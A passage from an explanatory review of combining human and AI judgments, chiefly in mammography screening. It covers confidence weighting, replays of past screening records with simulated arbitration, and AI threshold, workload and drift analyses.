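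However, the combination raises the loss for patients of the second type from 0.35 with the doctors alone to 0.46. Donahue and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, whenever the combination beats both the human and the AI overall, at least one type of case does worse than it did with the human alone.

### Following the more confident answer

One way to vary the weights is to follow whichever party is more confident in each case. With two possible answers and a cut-off of 50%, this gives the same decisions as averaging the probabilities. If a radiologist puts the chance of cancer at 30% and the AI puts it at 80%, both methods give the AI's answer, because 80% is further from 50% than 30% is, and the average, 55%, is above the cut-off.

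Screening needs a cut-off well below 50%. A radiologist who recalls a woman because she has a 10% chance of cancer is still 90% sure she is healthy, so a programme that followed the more confident answer would recall almost no one. It can instead average the radiologist's and the AI's probabilities and compare the result with its own break-even share, the chance of cancer at which recall becomes worthwhile.

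The rule needs both parties' confidence to be calibrated, because an overconfident party wins disputes it should lose. Peng and colleagues proved that even calibration is not enough for a guarantee. Calibrated confidence can also be useless for choosing between answers. For example, a model that is right 69% of the time and reports 69% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

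In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) calibrated the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, but it was still similar for right and wrong answers. On three sets of questions about detecting deception, the calibrated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, had more success with a simple logistic regression. The regression combines each party's answer with its confidence, and they fitted it to past cases to set a weight for each party. Neuroscientists and three Llama 2 language models saw pairs of abstracts, one real and one with altered results, and had to pick the real one. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but adding a human improved every team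 of one, two or three models. When Yáñez and colleagues set all confidence values to 1, teams with a human were no longer reliably better than teams without one.

Removing confidence made no difference to human–machine teams on the distorted photographs from Steyvers and colleagues. Yáñez and colleagues attribute this to the networks giving high scores to most of their answers. Steyvers and colleagues did gain from confidence on the same photographs, so its value must depend partly on the method used to combine judgments.

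### The Bayesian combination

Averaging two probabilities doesn't account for how much evidence they share. Suppose 1% of women have cancer, and a radiologist and an AI each put one woman's chance at 10%. If both rely on the same shadow, 10% is the right answer. If their evidence is independent given whether she has cancer, each one's evidence multiplies the odds by 11, from 1:99 to 1:9. Together, the evidence multiplies the odds by 121, which makes her chance of cancer 55%.

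Steyvers and colleagues use a model to estimate this overlap from data. They assume that, for every photograph, the person and the network each have a score for each of the 16 categories. The scores tend to be higher for the true category, and the person's scores are correlated with the network's. Only the network's scores are visible, so they also assume that the person usually picks the category with their highest score and reports low, medium or high confidence depending on how high that score is. They use photographs with known answers to estimate the correlation, the cut-offs between confidence levels and each party's skill. The model then calculates the probability of each category for new photographs.

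Neither party has to be calibrated beforehand, because the model learns from past cases how much weight to give "medium" confidence. Those cases must have known answers and resemble the new ones. Steyvers and colleagues had few answers from each person, so they used one set of values for everybody, which meant that an overconfident person's "high" counted as much as a careful person's.

The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. This is why a mixed pair often beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks, even when one member was weaker, but only if the person and the network had fairly similar accuracy. The model predicts that even with uncorrelated errors, a mixed pair would do better only if the gap in accuracy stayed within a limit.

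### Tests on recorded judgments

Averaging human and machine judgments is older than modern AI. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) studied five business forecasting problems in which a manager and a simple statistical model predicted the same outcomes. Combining the two forecasts always beat using either alone. On average, the combination raised R², the share of variation in outcomes that the forecasts explained, by 0.09 over the better of the two, a relative gain of 16%. Blattberg and Hoch also assessed the rule of thumb in the paper's subtitle, which gives the model and the manager equal weight.

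Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) tested equal weighting of expert and algorithm judgments in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*. They gave 57 forensic face examiners three months to compare 20 difficult pairs of photographs with their own tools and grade each pair on a seven-point scale. Four algorithms scored the same pairs, and the researchers rescaled each algorithm's scores and averaged them with each examiner's grades. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair receives a higher score than a randomly chosen non-matching one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect accuracy.

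The median examiner had an AUC of 0.93 and the best algorithm 0.96. Averaging one examiner's judgments with that algorithm's scores gave a median AUC of 1.0, better than averaging two examiners' judgments. Adding an algorithm with an AUC of only 0.76 helped as much as adding a second examiner, but adding the weakest algorithm, at 0.68, did not improve on an examiner working alone. The test used only 20 pairs, so a median of 1.0 is weak evidence that the combination would rarely err in real cases. AUC also measures only how well the scores rank the pairs, so someone still has to choose a threshold.

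Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, extended pooling to questions with thousands of possible answers. They used 2,133 written patient cases with 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians, and asked five language models for the five most likely diagnoses in each case. Software matched different names for the same disease. Each physician's or model's first choice scored 1 point, its second 1/2 and its third 1/3, multiplied by a weight based on that physician's or model's accuracy on other cases. The diagnosis with the most total points came first in the pooled list.

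One physician combined with one model did better than either alone, although four of the five models beat the average physician. Learned weights usually beat equal ones, but equal weights generally worked too. Combining them helps partly because physicians and models make different errors. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases, and individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of those. With tens of thousands of disorders to choose from, two sources rarely make the same mistake, so pooling adds support to correct diagnoses more often than to wrong ones. Pooling cannot benefit in this way on a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer. Zöller and colleagues regard their gain as an upper bound for clinical practice, because the editors who chose the cases may have left out many simple ones.

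### Averaging compared with a human final decision

In the tests above, a formula made the final decision. When a person makes it, much of the AI's advantage can be lost. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the physicians without access. The trial did not test averaging the physicians' judgments with the model's.

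Xu and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison. On 122 questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, the model was right 37.7% of the time, and a majority vote of lay participants was right 28.4% of the time. When participants saw the model's two most likely answers before giving their own, their accuracy rose to 38.3%. Accuracy improved by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, and that smaller gain could be due to chance.

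Xu and colleagues also used confidence to choose between the model's answer and the person's. When they analysed each participant separately, this method beat both the model and the unaided participants. It worked about equally well whether or not participants had seen the model's suggestions, so showing the suggestions brought no clear benefit over combining independent answers. When they used majority votes instead, none of the differences was statistically significant.

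### When the AI is much stronger

The formulas predict that equal weights will fail when the AI is much stronger, and that even the best weights will add little unless the person's errors are largely unrelated to the AI's. In the 2025 face recognition study, Phillips and colleagues averaged an algorithm's scores with the grades of each of 73 people, from students to forensic examiners. The algorithm alone had an AUC of 0.947. The combinations had a mean AUC of 0.962, but 18 of the 73 were worse than the algorithm alone. Averaging helped less when the gap in accuracy between the person and the algorithm was larger.

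They then averaged only when the person's AUC was within 0.092 of the algorithm's, and otherwise used the algorithm alone. This raised the mean to 0.969. On the 20 pairs from the 2018 study, with 184 people and an algorithm at 0.958, averaging every person's grades with the algorithm's gave a mean of 0.944, lower than the algorithm alone. Averaging selectively gave 0.975, but the best cut-off was 0.188, about twice as large. The researchers chose both cut-offs using the same answers they used to measure the gain, so the results are probably optimistic. A programme would have to find its own cut-off, or give weaker readers a smaller weight instead of none.

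Across all 952 test questions from Xu and colleagues, the gap was larger, with the model scoring 68.9% and the participants' majority vote 49.9%. The best confidence rule reached 69.3%, a gain far too small for the study to distinguish from chance. That rule used the model's answer for at least 93% of questions. The participants were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so a rule that chose the correct answer whenever either had it would have gained 8.9 percentage points over the model alone. Specialists might have added more than these lay participants did.

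The more encouraging results come from studies in which people and the AI were closer in accuracy. Yáñez and colleagues avoided the most accurate language models because people might have nothing to add to a far better model. Zöller and colleagues used models from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones are much stronger. A programme using a newer model can still gain from human judgments if it can identify the cases that people are likely to get right and the AI wrong, but the AI's confidence has so far been a poor guide to which cases those are.

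## Replays of past screening records

To replay past screening with an AI as one of the readers, researchers need stored mammograms, the readers' recorded decisions and a record of which women later had cancer. Many programmes keep all three, and the largest replays cover hundreds of thousands of screens.

### How a replay works

The usual replay puts the AI in the second reader's place and has five steps:

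1. Take the first reader's recorded decision on each woman.
2. Run the AI on her stored images and turn its score into a flag or an all-clear, using a set operating threshold.
3. If the first reader and the AI agree, let their answer stand, whatever the second reader or an arbitrator decided at the time.
4. If they disagree, assign an outcome as though someone had arbitrated.
5. Compare the outcomes with the cancer records and with the programme's actual decisions.

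The fourth step is the weak one because the programme arbitrated cases where two people disagreed, and these are often not the cases where a person and an AI disagree.

| First reader | Second reader | AI | Did anyone arbitrate at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears | Flags | Flags | Yes |
| Flags | Clears | Clears | Yes |
| Clears | Clears | Flags | No |
| Flags | Flags | Clears | Only if the centre also reviewed agreed recalls |

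The most important group is the women whom only the AI flagged. It includes every cancer the AI could add to those the two readers noticed, along with many false alarms.

### Reusing the old decisions

*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) tested Mia, the tool from the Aberdeen example, on 275,900 mammograms from three English centres and one Hungarian centre. When Mia and the first reader disagreed, the researchers used the original arbitration decision if there was one, and otherwise the second reader's decision. Mia disagreed with the first reader on 12.3% of cases, while the two human readers had disagreed on only 3.3%, so most of Mia's disagreements had no arbitration on record.

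In the English centres, sensitivity fell from 86.1% to 83.9% and the recall rate stayed at 3.8%. In Hungary, sensitivity fell from 88.8% to 87.5% and the recall rate from 9.2% to 7.8%. Sharma and colleagues had decided in advance to accept results up to 10% worse, in relative terms, than double reading, and every measure met that standard at every centre.

The method is very likely to produce a result close to that of double reading. If no arbitration is on record, the two readers agreed, so using the second reader's decision confirms the first reader's and ignores the AI output. A woman whom both readers cleared therefore stays cleared, however high her AI score. Except for agreed recalls that a centre had arbitrated, the AI can change an outcome only where the two readers disagreed and its output matches the first reader's decision, which removes the arbitration.

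The study's counts show how easily an AI could pass the replay's test of sensitivity. First readers had flagged 2,086 of the 2,310 cancers found at screening. The replay would keep all of these whatever the AI answered, because the old decision to recall would settle any disagreement. The other 224 would be lost only if the AI cleared them. Software that tossed a coin would therefore lose about 112 cancers and keep 95% of the total, well within the 10% margin for sensitivity. Mia did better than a coin, but the replay was a weak test of how many cancers it would find.

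The same assumption hides most of what the AI might add. Mia flagged 111 of the 373 interval cancers and the first readers flagged 26, but only 27 of Mia's 111 were still recalled after the simulated arbitration. Sharma and colleagues regard their detection figures as a lower bound, partly because the second readers were less sensitive than real arbitrators.

### Drawing the missing decisions at random

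In *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024) object that reusing second readings makes the AI procedure look too much like ordinary double reading. They also criticise a replay that left out the unarbitrated disagreements, because the remaining cases are a selected sample. In their replay of 249,402 Danish mammograms, they kept the old arbitrations where the AI and the remaining reader disagreed, and simulated the missing ones to match the original arbitrators' accuracy.

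Researchers in the Australian state of Victoria simulated arbitration in a similar way, on 149,105 screening episodes. The programme's third readers had recalled 97.5% of the women with cancer who reached them and cleared 56.3% of those without it. In each simulated arbitration, the computer looked up whether the woman had cancer, then recalled her with a probability of 97.5% if she did and 43.7% if she did not. With the AI in place of one reader, the programme would have found 33 more cancers and recalled 354 fewer healthy women.

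The Danish result depended on which reader the AI replaced. When it replaced the first reader, the programme found 6.09 cancers per 1,000 screens, against 6.03 with two human readers, a difference that could be due to chance. When it replaced the second reader, the figure fell to 5.91, and sensitivity was about 1.5 percentage points lower. The second readers in this region were more experienced, so the AI was replacing the stronger reader in each pair. A replay that tests the AI in only one position can miss this difference.

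The old arbitrators' 97.5% accuracy comes from cases in which one of two radiologists had already seen something suspicious, but the replay also applies it to cancers that both had missed. The Victorian researchers defended their method by pointing out that a difficult cancer is difficult for any reader, so reusing a displaced reader as the arbitrator would understate sensitivity. By the same reasoning, a cancer that two readers missed will probably be hard for the arbitrator too.

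In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, people actually arbitrated, and they kept only about a quarter of the interval cancers that the first reader or the AI had flagged. The AI and the centres were different, but this is much closer to the 27 out of 111 in Sharma and colleagues' replay than to 97.5%. The Victorian gain of 33 cancers may therefore be too high.

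### Trying a range of assumptions

Researchers can test a range of accuracies for the arbitrator, instead of choosing one, to find out how accurate the arbitrator would have to be. Marinovich, Lotter and Waddell did this with 108,970 screens from Western Australia. In 20,120 of them, almost one in five, the radiologist and the AI disagreed and nobody had arbitrated. The researchers assigned recall decisions to these screens at random in 1,000 simulations, varying the probability of recall for screen-detected cancers, interval cancers and healthy women.

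The programme found 6.97 cancers per 1,000 screens. If arbitrators had recalled every woman with cancer among the disagreements, the figure would have been 7.30. An earlier replay of the same cohort, *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening* (2023), reached the opposite conclusion. It used the second reader's decision where there was no arbitration, and a review of such studies by Sossavi, Roy and Molière, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, gives its result as 6.37 per 1,000. Depending on the assumption, the result ranges from 66 fewer cancers than the programme found to about 35 more.

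Arbitrators who recalled every screen-detected cancer among the disagreements would also have to recall at least 63% of the interval cancers to have a more than 95% chance of beating the programme. If they recalled only 80% of the screen-detected cancers, they would need to recall 91% of the interval cancers. The arbitrators who kept about a quarter would fall well short of both figures.

False alarms set another limit, because the recall rate would exceed the programme's 3.38% if arbitrators recalled more than 6.5% of the healthy women among the disagreements. If they recalled 43.7%, the rate from Victoria, these disagreements alone would produce more than 8,000 false recalls, over twice the programme's total of 3,684 recalls. Arbitrators would surely become stricter with so many more healthy women to assess, and would then likely dismiss more cancers too. Marinovich and colleagues varied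 the two rates separately, but in practice the rates would probably change together.

### Replays without a simulated arbitrator

Some replays avoid the problem by applying a fixed rule. Sossavi and colleagues describe a German replay of 17,884 screens in which believe-the-positive raised the recall rate from 13.4% to 25.4% but found the same 115 cancers. The replay had no consensus meeting to cancel any of the recalls, so 25.4% is a maximum.

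Sossavi and colleagues' review pools six studies in which an AI replaced a reader. On average, detection was 0.98 times that of double reading and recall was 1.12 times, but the effect on recall ranged from a modest fall to a 90% rise. They attribute the outliers to the believe-the-positive rule. Because the procedures differ so much, the averages are of little use for predicting the results of any one of them.

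Other replays give the AI the final decision on the clearest cases only. It recalls the women with the highest scores, clears those with the lowest, and leaves the rest to two readers and an arbitrator, whose old decisions are all on record. The Victorian researchers compared this design with four others, three of which appear in the table. (In the remaining one, a single reader sees the AI's answer, so the result depends on how that reader responds.)

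| Pathway in the Victorian replay | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers and an arbitrator, as recorded | 79.8% | 96.0% |
| AI alone | 75.0% | 96.0% |
| AI replaces one reader, with a simulated arbitrator | 82.3% | 96.3% |
| AI settles the highest and lowest scores, people the rest | 81.7% | 96.6% |
| One reader for the lowest-scoring 90%, the usual process for the rest | 77.2% | 95.7% |

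Letting the AI decide the extremes found 25 more cancers than the programme did, with 779 fewer unnecessary recalls. In the Danish replay, a similar design raised sensitivity by 1.3 percentage points. These gains are easier to trust than those that rely on an invented arbitrator, although calculating them still requires assuming that further tests would have found the cancer in every woman the AI recalled correctly. Elhakim and colleagues also chose their cut-offs on the same records they used to measure the result, which tends to overstate the AI's performance, whereas the Victorian researchers used a separate group of women to set theirs.

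A replay can also stop before arbitration. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's AI on the mammograms of 115,973 women from five English services. Replacing the second reader with the AI raised cancer detection by 17.7% or 20.2%, depending on which cases a service sends to arbitration. But they could not model the arbitrators' decisions, so they counted cancers that reached arbitration or assessment. Using these figures to forecast how many cancers would be found assumes that arbitrators never dismiss a woman with cancer.

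### When a false alarm turns out to be a cancer

The length of follow-up can change the result as much as the arbitration assumption. Screen-detected cancers are those that the programme's readers recalled, so double reading finds 100% of them by definition, and no other procedure can do better. When the AI flags a woman whom both readers cleared, the flag looks like a false alarm unless follow-up is long enough to include a later cancer diagnosis.

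*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports an earlier replay from the same Danish region, in which a different AI replaced the first reader on 257,671 mammograms. At the lower of two thresholds, the AI procedure found 1,425 of the 1,479 screen-detected cancers, 54 fewer than double reading. When the same decisions were scored with interval cancers included, the AI procedure found 1,555 cancers and double reading found 1,509.

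A Dutch replay shows how many cancers a short follow-up can miss. *AI as an independent second reader* (Van Winkel, Peters, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI both alone and as a second reader. According to AuntMinnie's *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening*, the study covered 42,236 mammograms, of which 580 counted as positive after follow-up. Screening had found 291 of these cancers. Another 102 were interval cancers, and 187 were found even later. These last two groups make up half of the total, and without the follow-up, any AI flag on them would have counted as a false alarm. *Large Mammography Study Affirms Value of AI in Breast Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2025) reports that the AI raised overall sensitivity, including for interval and later cancers. The journal has since corrected the specificity it published for the AI working alone.

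Longer follow-up can also give the AI too much credit. The AI may flag a woman who later develops cancer but mark the wrong place, or flag her before the tumour existed. In Kelly and colleagues' replay, the AI flagged 25.0% of the women who later had an interval cancer. It flagged 6.5% of all women, so chance alone would account for roughly a quarter of the interval cancers it flagged. Among those flagged cancers, the AI marked the correct breast in 88.0% and the exact lesion in 58.1%. An arbitrator shown a mark on healthy tissue has little reason to recall the woman, even if she has a cancer elsewhere.

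Follow-up also doesn't help when the simulated arbitration is assumed to discard the AI's flags. Sharma and colleagues had more complete records of interval cancers for women screened in 2015. Mia flagged 34 of the 92 interval cancers in that group, a higher share than in the full data, but only four of the 34 were still recalled after the simulated arbitration.

### What a replay cannot show about behaviour

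Every recorded decision in a replay comes from a person who was working without the AI. First readers knew that a colleague would also read the mammogram, and they might have been more or less cautious if the other reader had been a machine. Sharma and colleagues assume that an arbitrator would have made the same decision if the second opinion had come from the AI, and say that only prospective studies can test this.

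If the AI clears the lowest-scoring women, the remaining mammograms will also contain a higher proportion of cancers, which may affect how readily readers recall women. The Victorian replay did not account for this. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* points out that radiologists' accuracy is associated with how many mammograms they read each year, so replacing them as first readers could eventually affect the accuracy of the readers the procedure still depends on.

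The Victorian researchers tried to model one kind of behaviour, automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. In their simulation, a person who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer with a set probability, which the researchers raised in steps to 50%. In one version people switched regardless of who was right, in another only when the AI was right, and in a third only when it was wrong.

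Where the AI replaced a reader, only the arbitrator saw its answer. Sensitivity stayed above that of ordinary double reading until arbitrators switched to the AI's answer in about 30% of disagreements, whether they switched regardless of who was right or only when the AI was wrong. If they always switched, the AI would decide every case and sensitivity would fall to the AI's own 75.0%. The same bias raised sensitivity for a single reader, because the average radiologist had a sensitivity of 66.3% and following the AI more often brought the result closer to the AI's.

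These results show what would follow from a given amount of deference, but the researchers assumed those amounts rather than observing them. They also assumed that people were equally likely to switch whether the AI's score was barely above the threshold or close to the maximum. The 30% figure depends on the simulated arbitrator, who already recalls 97.5% of cancers and so could find almost no more by following the AI's flags. An arbitrator who dismissed most of the interval cancers that the AI flagged might find more cancers by deferring to the AI more often.

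## Setting the AI's threshold: discordance, workload and cost

The results of every replay depend on the AI's operating threshold. Raising it reduces the number of women flagged only by the AI but increases the number flagged only by the radiologist, because the AI no longer flags some women whom both flagged at the lower threshold.

The table uses the 10,000 women from the earlier example, 100 of whom have cancer. The radiologist has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and the errors are independent. The numbers in brackets are women with cancer.

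| AI sensitivity / specificity | Only the AI flags | Only the radiologist flags | Discordance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 86% | 1,335 (18) | 434 (8) | 17.7% |
| 85% / 93% | 675 (17) | 472 (12) | 11.5% |
| 78% / 97% | 298 (16) | 498 (18) | 8.0% |
| 65% / 99% | 107 (13) | 518 (28) | 6.3% |

Raising the AI's threshold changes its output only for women whose scores lie between the old threshold and the new one. It removes the disagreement over those the radiologist cleared and creates disagreement over those the radiologist flagged. The discordance rate therefore falls if the radiologist cleared more than half of this group, which is usual in screening because radiologists clear the great majority of women.

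Women on whom the AI and the radiologist disagree are also more likely to have cancer when the AI's threshold is higher. At the lowest threshold in the table, 1.3% of the women flagged only by the AI have cancer, and at the highest, 12% do. For women flagged only by the radiologist, the share rises from 1.8% to 5.4%, because the AI's all-clear is weaker evidence that a woman is healthy when the threshold is high.

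### The best threshold for the procedure

Suppose a missed cancer does 30 times as much harm as a false alarm. If the AI worked alone, the third of the four thresholds would be best, with 78% sensitivity and 97% specificity. Moving down to the second would find seven more cancers but cause 396 more false alarms, or about 57 for each additional cancer.

With the arbitrator from the earlier example (80% sensitivity, 90% specificity), moving from the third threshold to the second finds only 2.2 more cancers. But it causes only 55 more false alarms, or 25 for each additional cancer, so the second threshold is now better. Half of the gain comes from cancers that the radiologist had already flagged. Once the AI flags them too, the two agree, so the arbitrator can't dismiss them.

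This calculation leaves out the arbitrator's time. The lower threshold also produces 352 more arbitrations, about 157 for each additional cancer, so a programme short of senior readers may prefer the higher one.

To choose a threshold, a programme needs to compare the extra reviews and recalls with the extra cancers detected. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that in Aberdeen, the AI system Mia flagged 1,345 women for an additional review at the threshold in use, which led to 55 recalls and 11 detected cancers. At a higher threshold it would have flagged 896, with 45 recalls and 10 cancers. The threshold in use therefore added 449 reviews, ten recalls and one detected cancer. One cancer is too few to settle which threshold was better.

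### The Danish comparison

The first Danish replay, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, compared two thresholds for an AI replacing the first reader. The researchers set the lower threshold to match the average first reader's sensitivity and the higher one to match the first reader's specificity. They simulated any missing arbitrations, as in the later Danish replay.

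| Procedure | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recall rate | Arbitration rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 63.7% | 97.8% | 2.7% | – |
| AI alone, lower threshold | 63.7% | 96.5% | 4.0% | – |
| AI alone, higher threshold | 58.6% | 97.8% | 2.7% | – |
| Two readers and an arbitrator | 73.9% | 97.9% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| AI as first reader, lower threshold | 76.2% | 97.3% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| AI as first reader, higher threshold | 74.6% | 97.9% | 2.7% | 4.0% |

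At the higher threshold, the AI's accuracy on its own would have been a poor guide to how well it worked with radiologists. The AI alone found 104 fewer cancers than the first readers it replaced, but the full procedure found 13 more than double reading had, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI missed many cancers that are found at screening, but the second reader and the arbitrator caught most of these, and the AI found some interval cancers that the radiologists had missed.

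The lower threshold found 46 more cancers than double reading but led to 1,708 more recalls, so about one in 37 of the extra recalls was for a woman with cancer. Under the break-even rule, the lower threshold is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is at least 36 times as bad as a false alarm. The real ratio is probably less favourable, because replays can give the AI too much credit for interval cancers.

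The two thresholds were 9.57 and 9.71 on a scale from 0 to 10. This small difference changed the number of arbitrations by almost 3,000. The researchers chose and tested both values on the same mammograms, so another programme could not expect the same results from them. The researchers thought only the higher threshold would reliably relieve the shortage of radiologists, because the additional recalls at the lower one would offset some of the reduction in reading work.

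### The workload formula

An AI that replaces a reader saves one reading per case but usually creates more arbitrations. Suppose a programme has N cases and each arbitration takes as much staff time as k single readings. Two human readers send a share h of cases to arbitration, and a human and an AI send a share a. The total work, in single readings, is

two human readers: 2N + khN

one human reader and the AI: N + kaN.

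The AI saves work when the second total is smaller, which means

a − h < 1/k.

If arbitration takes as long as five readings, the AI saves work as long as it raises the arbitration rate by less than 20 percentage points. If a single further reading settles each case, the AI always saves work. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* shows this for photographs of the back of the eye. Two people looking for a blocked retinal vein disagreed on 0.2% to 0.3% of images, while a person and the AI disagreed on 7.3%. Across the three diseases in the study, the AI still reduced human readings by 46% to 49%.

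Kelly and colleagues applied the same accounting to their replay at five English services. Double reading took 249,916 readings and 7,740 arbitrations. With the AI as second reader, the figures were 133,943 and 12,408. They assumed that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, based on an earlier study's averages of 132 and 25 seconds. The totals are

249,916 + 5 × 7,740 = 288,616

133,943 + 5 × 12,408 = 195,983,

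a reduction of 32.1%. The number of readings did not quite halve because the AI could not process about 9,000 cases, such as women with breast implants, and these still needed two people. Overall, the AI saved 115,973 readings and added 4,668 arbitrations, so it would save time unless each arbitration took as long as about 25 readings.

In Sharma and colleagues' replay of Mia, the arbitration rate rose much more, from 3.3% to 12.3%, and the saving depends heavily on k. They estimated the saving at 44.8% if an arbitration takes as long as one reading and 30.0% if it takes four times as long. The formula gives the same figures, and the table applies it to other values.

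| Staff time per arbitration, in single readings | Change in work, Kelly and colleagues | Change in work, Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −43.2% | −44.8% |
| 5 | −32.1% | −25.4% |
| 12.5 | −16.6% | +5.2% |

The last row uses a Norwegian estimate from Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, which allows one minute for a reading and five minutes for a consensus discussion among an average of 2.5 radiologists. That makes k 12.5, so the break-even rise in arbitration is only 8 points. Hovda and colleagues deliberately rounded these times up from measured averages of 41 seconds for a reading and 132 seconds for a discussion. The measured averages would make k about 8. Even then, a programme that settles disagreements in meetings breaks even at a much smaller rise in arbitration than one that uses a lone arbitrator.

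All these figures assume that the replay predicts the disagreements correctly. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that simulations may understate the arbitration burden. In the companion study to Kelly and colleagues' replay, where people did arbitrate, the estimated saving in reader time was 36% to 44% (Xi and Golden, 2026, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*).

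### The time taken by recalls

The formula leaves out the further tests that every recalled woman needs. Hovda and colleagues allow an hour of a radiologist's time for each woman recalled, equal to 60 readings. Replacing one reader saves one reading per woman screened, so a rise in the recall rate of 1/60, or about 1.7 percentage points, would cancel the saving even if the arbitration rate did not change.

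Their national figures show the same thing. In 2024, Norwegian radiologists spent 6.5 working years reading screening mammograms, 2.9 on consensus and 6.2 on assessing recalled women. Replacing one reader with an AI would save about 3.3 years. A rise in the consensus rate from 7.2% to 10% would use up 1.2 of those years, and a rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would add 4.6 years of work, more than the AI would save. Radiologists at these centres spend only about 9% of their working time reading screening mammograms, so even the full saving would free less than 5% of their time.

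At the lower Danish threshold, the recall rate rose by about 0.66 percentage points. If each recall took an hour, as in Norway, the extra recalls would use up 40% of the reading time saved.

### Counting the AI only when it agrees

A programme can reduce arbitration without changing the threshold by changing what happens after a disagreement. Kheiron Medical Technologies' *Safe and effective integration of AI as supporting reader in double reading* (2022), from the company that makes Mia, describes such a design:

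1. A human reader and the AI each assess the mammogram.
2. If they agree, the AI counts as the second reader and the decision stands.
3. If they disagree, a second human reads the mammogram, as in ordinary double reading.
4. If the two humans disagree, the case goes to arbitration.

A case now reaches arbitration only if both the AI and the second human disagree with the first reader. If second readers behave as before, the arbitration rate cannot exceed that of ordinary double reading, however many women the AI flags. In a replay of 280,594 cases from the UK and Hungary, the design almost halved arbitration and removed up to 87.5% of second readings. Every screening measure was at least close enough to that of double reading to pass the study's tests.

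The workload is N + aN + kbN, where b is the share of cases that still reach arbitration. With the discordance rates from Sharma and colleagues and b at half the old arbitration rate, the design saves about 44% of the work whether k is 4 or 12.5. If the AI's disagreements went straight to arbitration instead, the design would save 30% when k is 4 and slightly increase the work when k is 12.5.

The drawback is that the AI cannot add a cancer that both humans would clear. If only the AI flags a woman and the second reader sees nothing, the two humans agree and she is not recalled. Sharma and colleagues filled in missing arbitrations by the same rule, so the fall of about two points in sensitivity in their English replay is a reasonable estimate of this design's effect with their version of Mia. The design would also leave most of the interval cancers that the AI flags undetected at screening.

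Second readers would also see only cases that they knew to be disputed, instead of mostly normal mammograms. Kheiron Medical Technologies acknowledges that the effect of this change needs more study. If second readers became more willing to recall women, both the arbitration rate and the number of cancers found could be higher than in the replay.

### Tuning by site and drift

A threshold that works at one screening centre may be wrong for another with different machines, patients or staffing. For each of five services, Kelly and colleagues used earlier mammograms from other women to find the threshold that gave the highest sensitivity while keeping the workload within agreed limits. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* reports that one site raised its threshold before launch to fit its staffing capacity, and the share of cases that the AI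 flagged fell from 11.2% to 7.4%.

The same threshold can also suit some women at a centre better than others. In Kelly and colleagues' replay, the AI flagged 7.1% of women attending for the first time, and first readers flagged 11.8%. Among women who had attended before, the rates calculated from the totals were about 6.4% for the AI and 4.5% for first readers. Radiologists could compare these women's mammograms with earlier ones, which the AI did not use. A programme might therefore do better with separate thresholds for the two groups, though the replay did not test this.

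New equipment can shift the AI's scores even if the threshold stays the same. The AI flagged 6.3% of women screened on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those screened on a newer Hologic model. If nearly all the additional flags were on women the first reader had cleared, and an arbitration took as long as five readings, the increase would offset almost a quarter of the reading time that the AI saves.

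Kelly and colleagues tested the AI at 12 London sites over the winter of 2023–24. The software read mammograms from 9,266 women but had no effect on their care. With thresholds based on mammograms from about 2016, it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while human first readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. It still ranked women with and without cancer about as well as it had on the older images, so the main problem was the threshold.

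After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds, aiming to keep the AI's flag rate no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's and the predicted arbitration rate below 2.5 times the human one. First readers flagged 4.7% of women at both services. The AI's flag rate fell to 6.7% at the first service, which just met the flag target, and to 10% at the second, which missed it by more than three percentage points.

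The researchers had to rely on recall rates because they could not yet know which women would develop interval cancers. Tuning an AI this way is risky because raising the threshold always reduces the number of flags, including those on women with cancer. The rates also varied widely from week to week, so it was hard to tell a lasting shift from chance. Kelly and colleagues expect that adjusting the threshold can correct moderate drift, but that a large change in imaging may require retraining the model.

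### Economic evaluations

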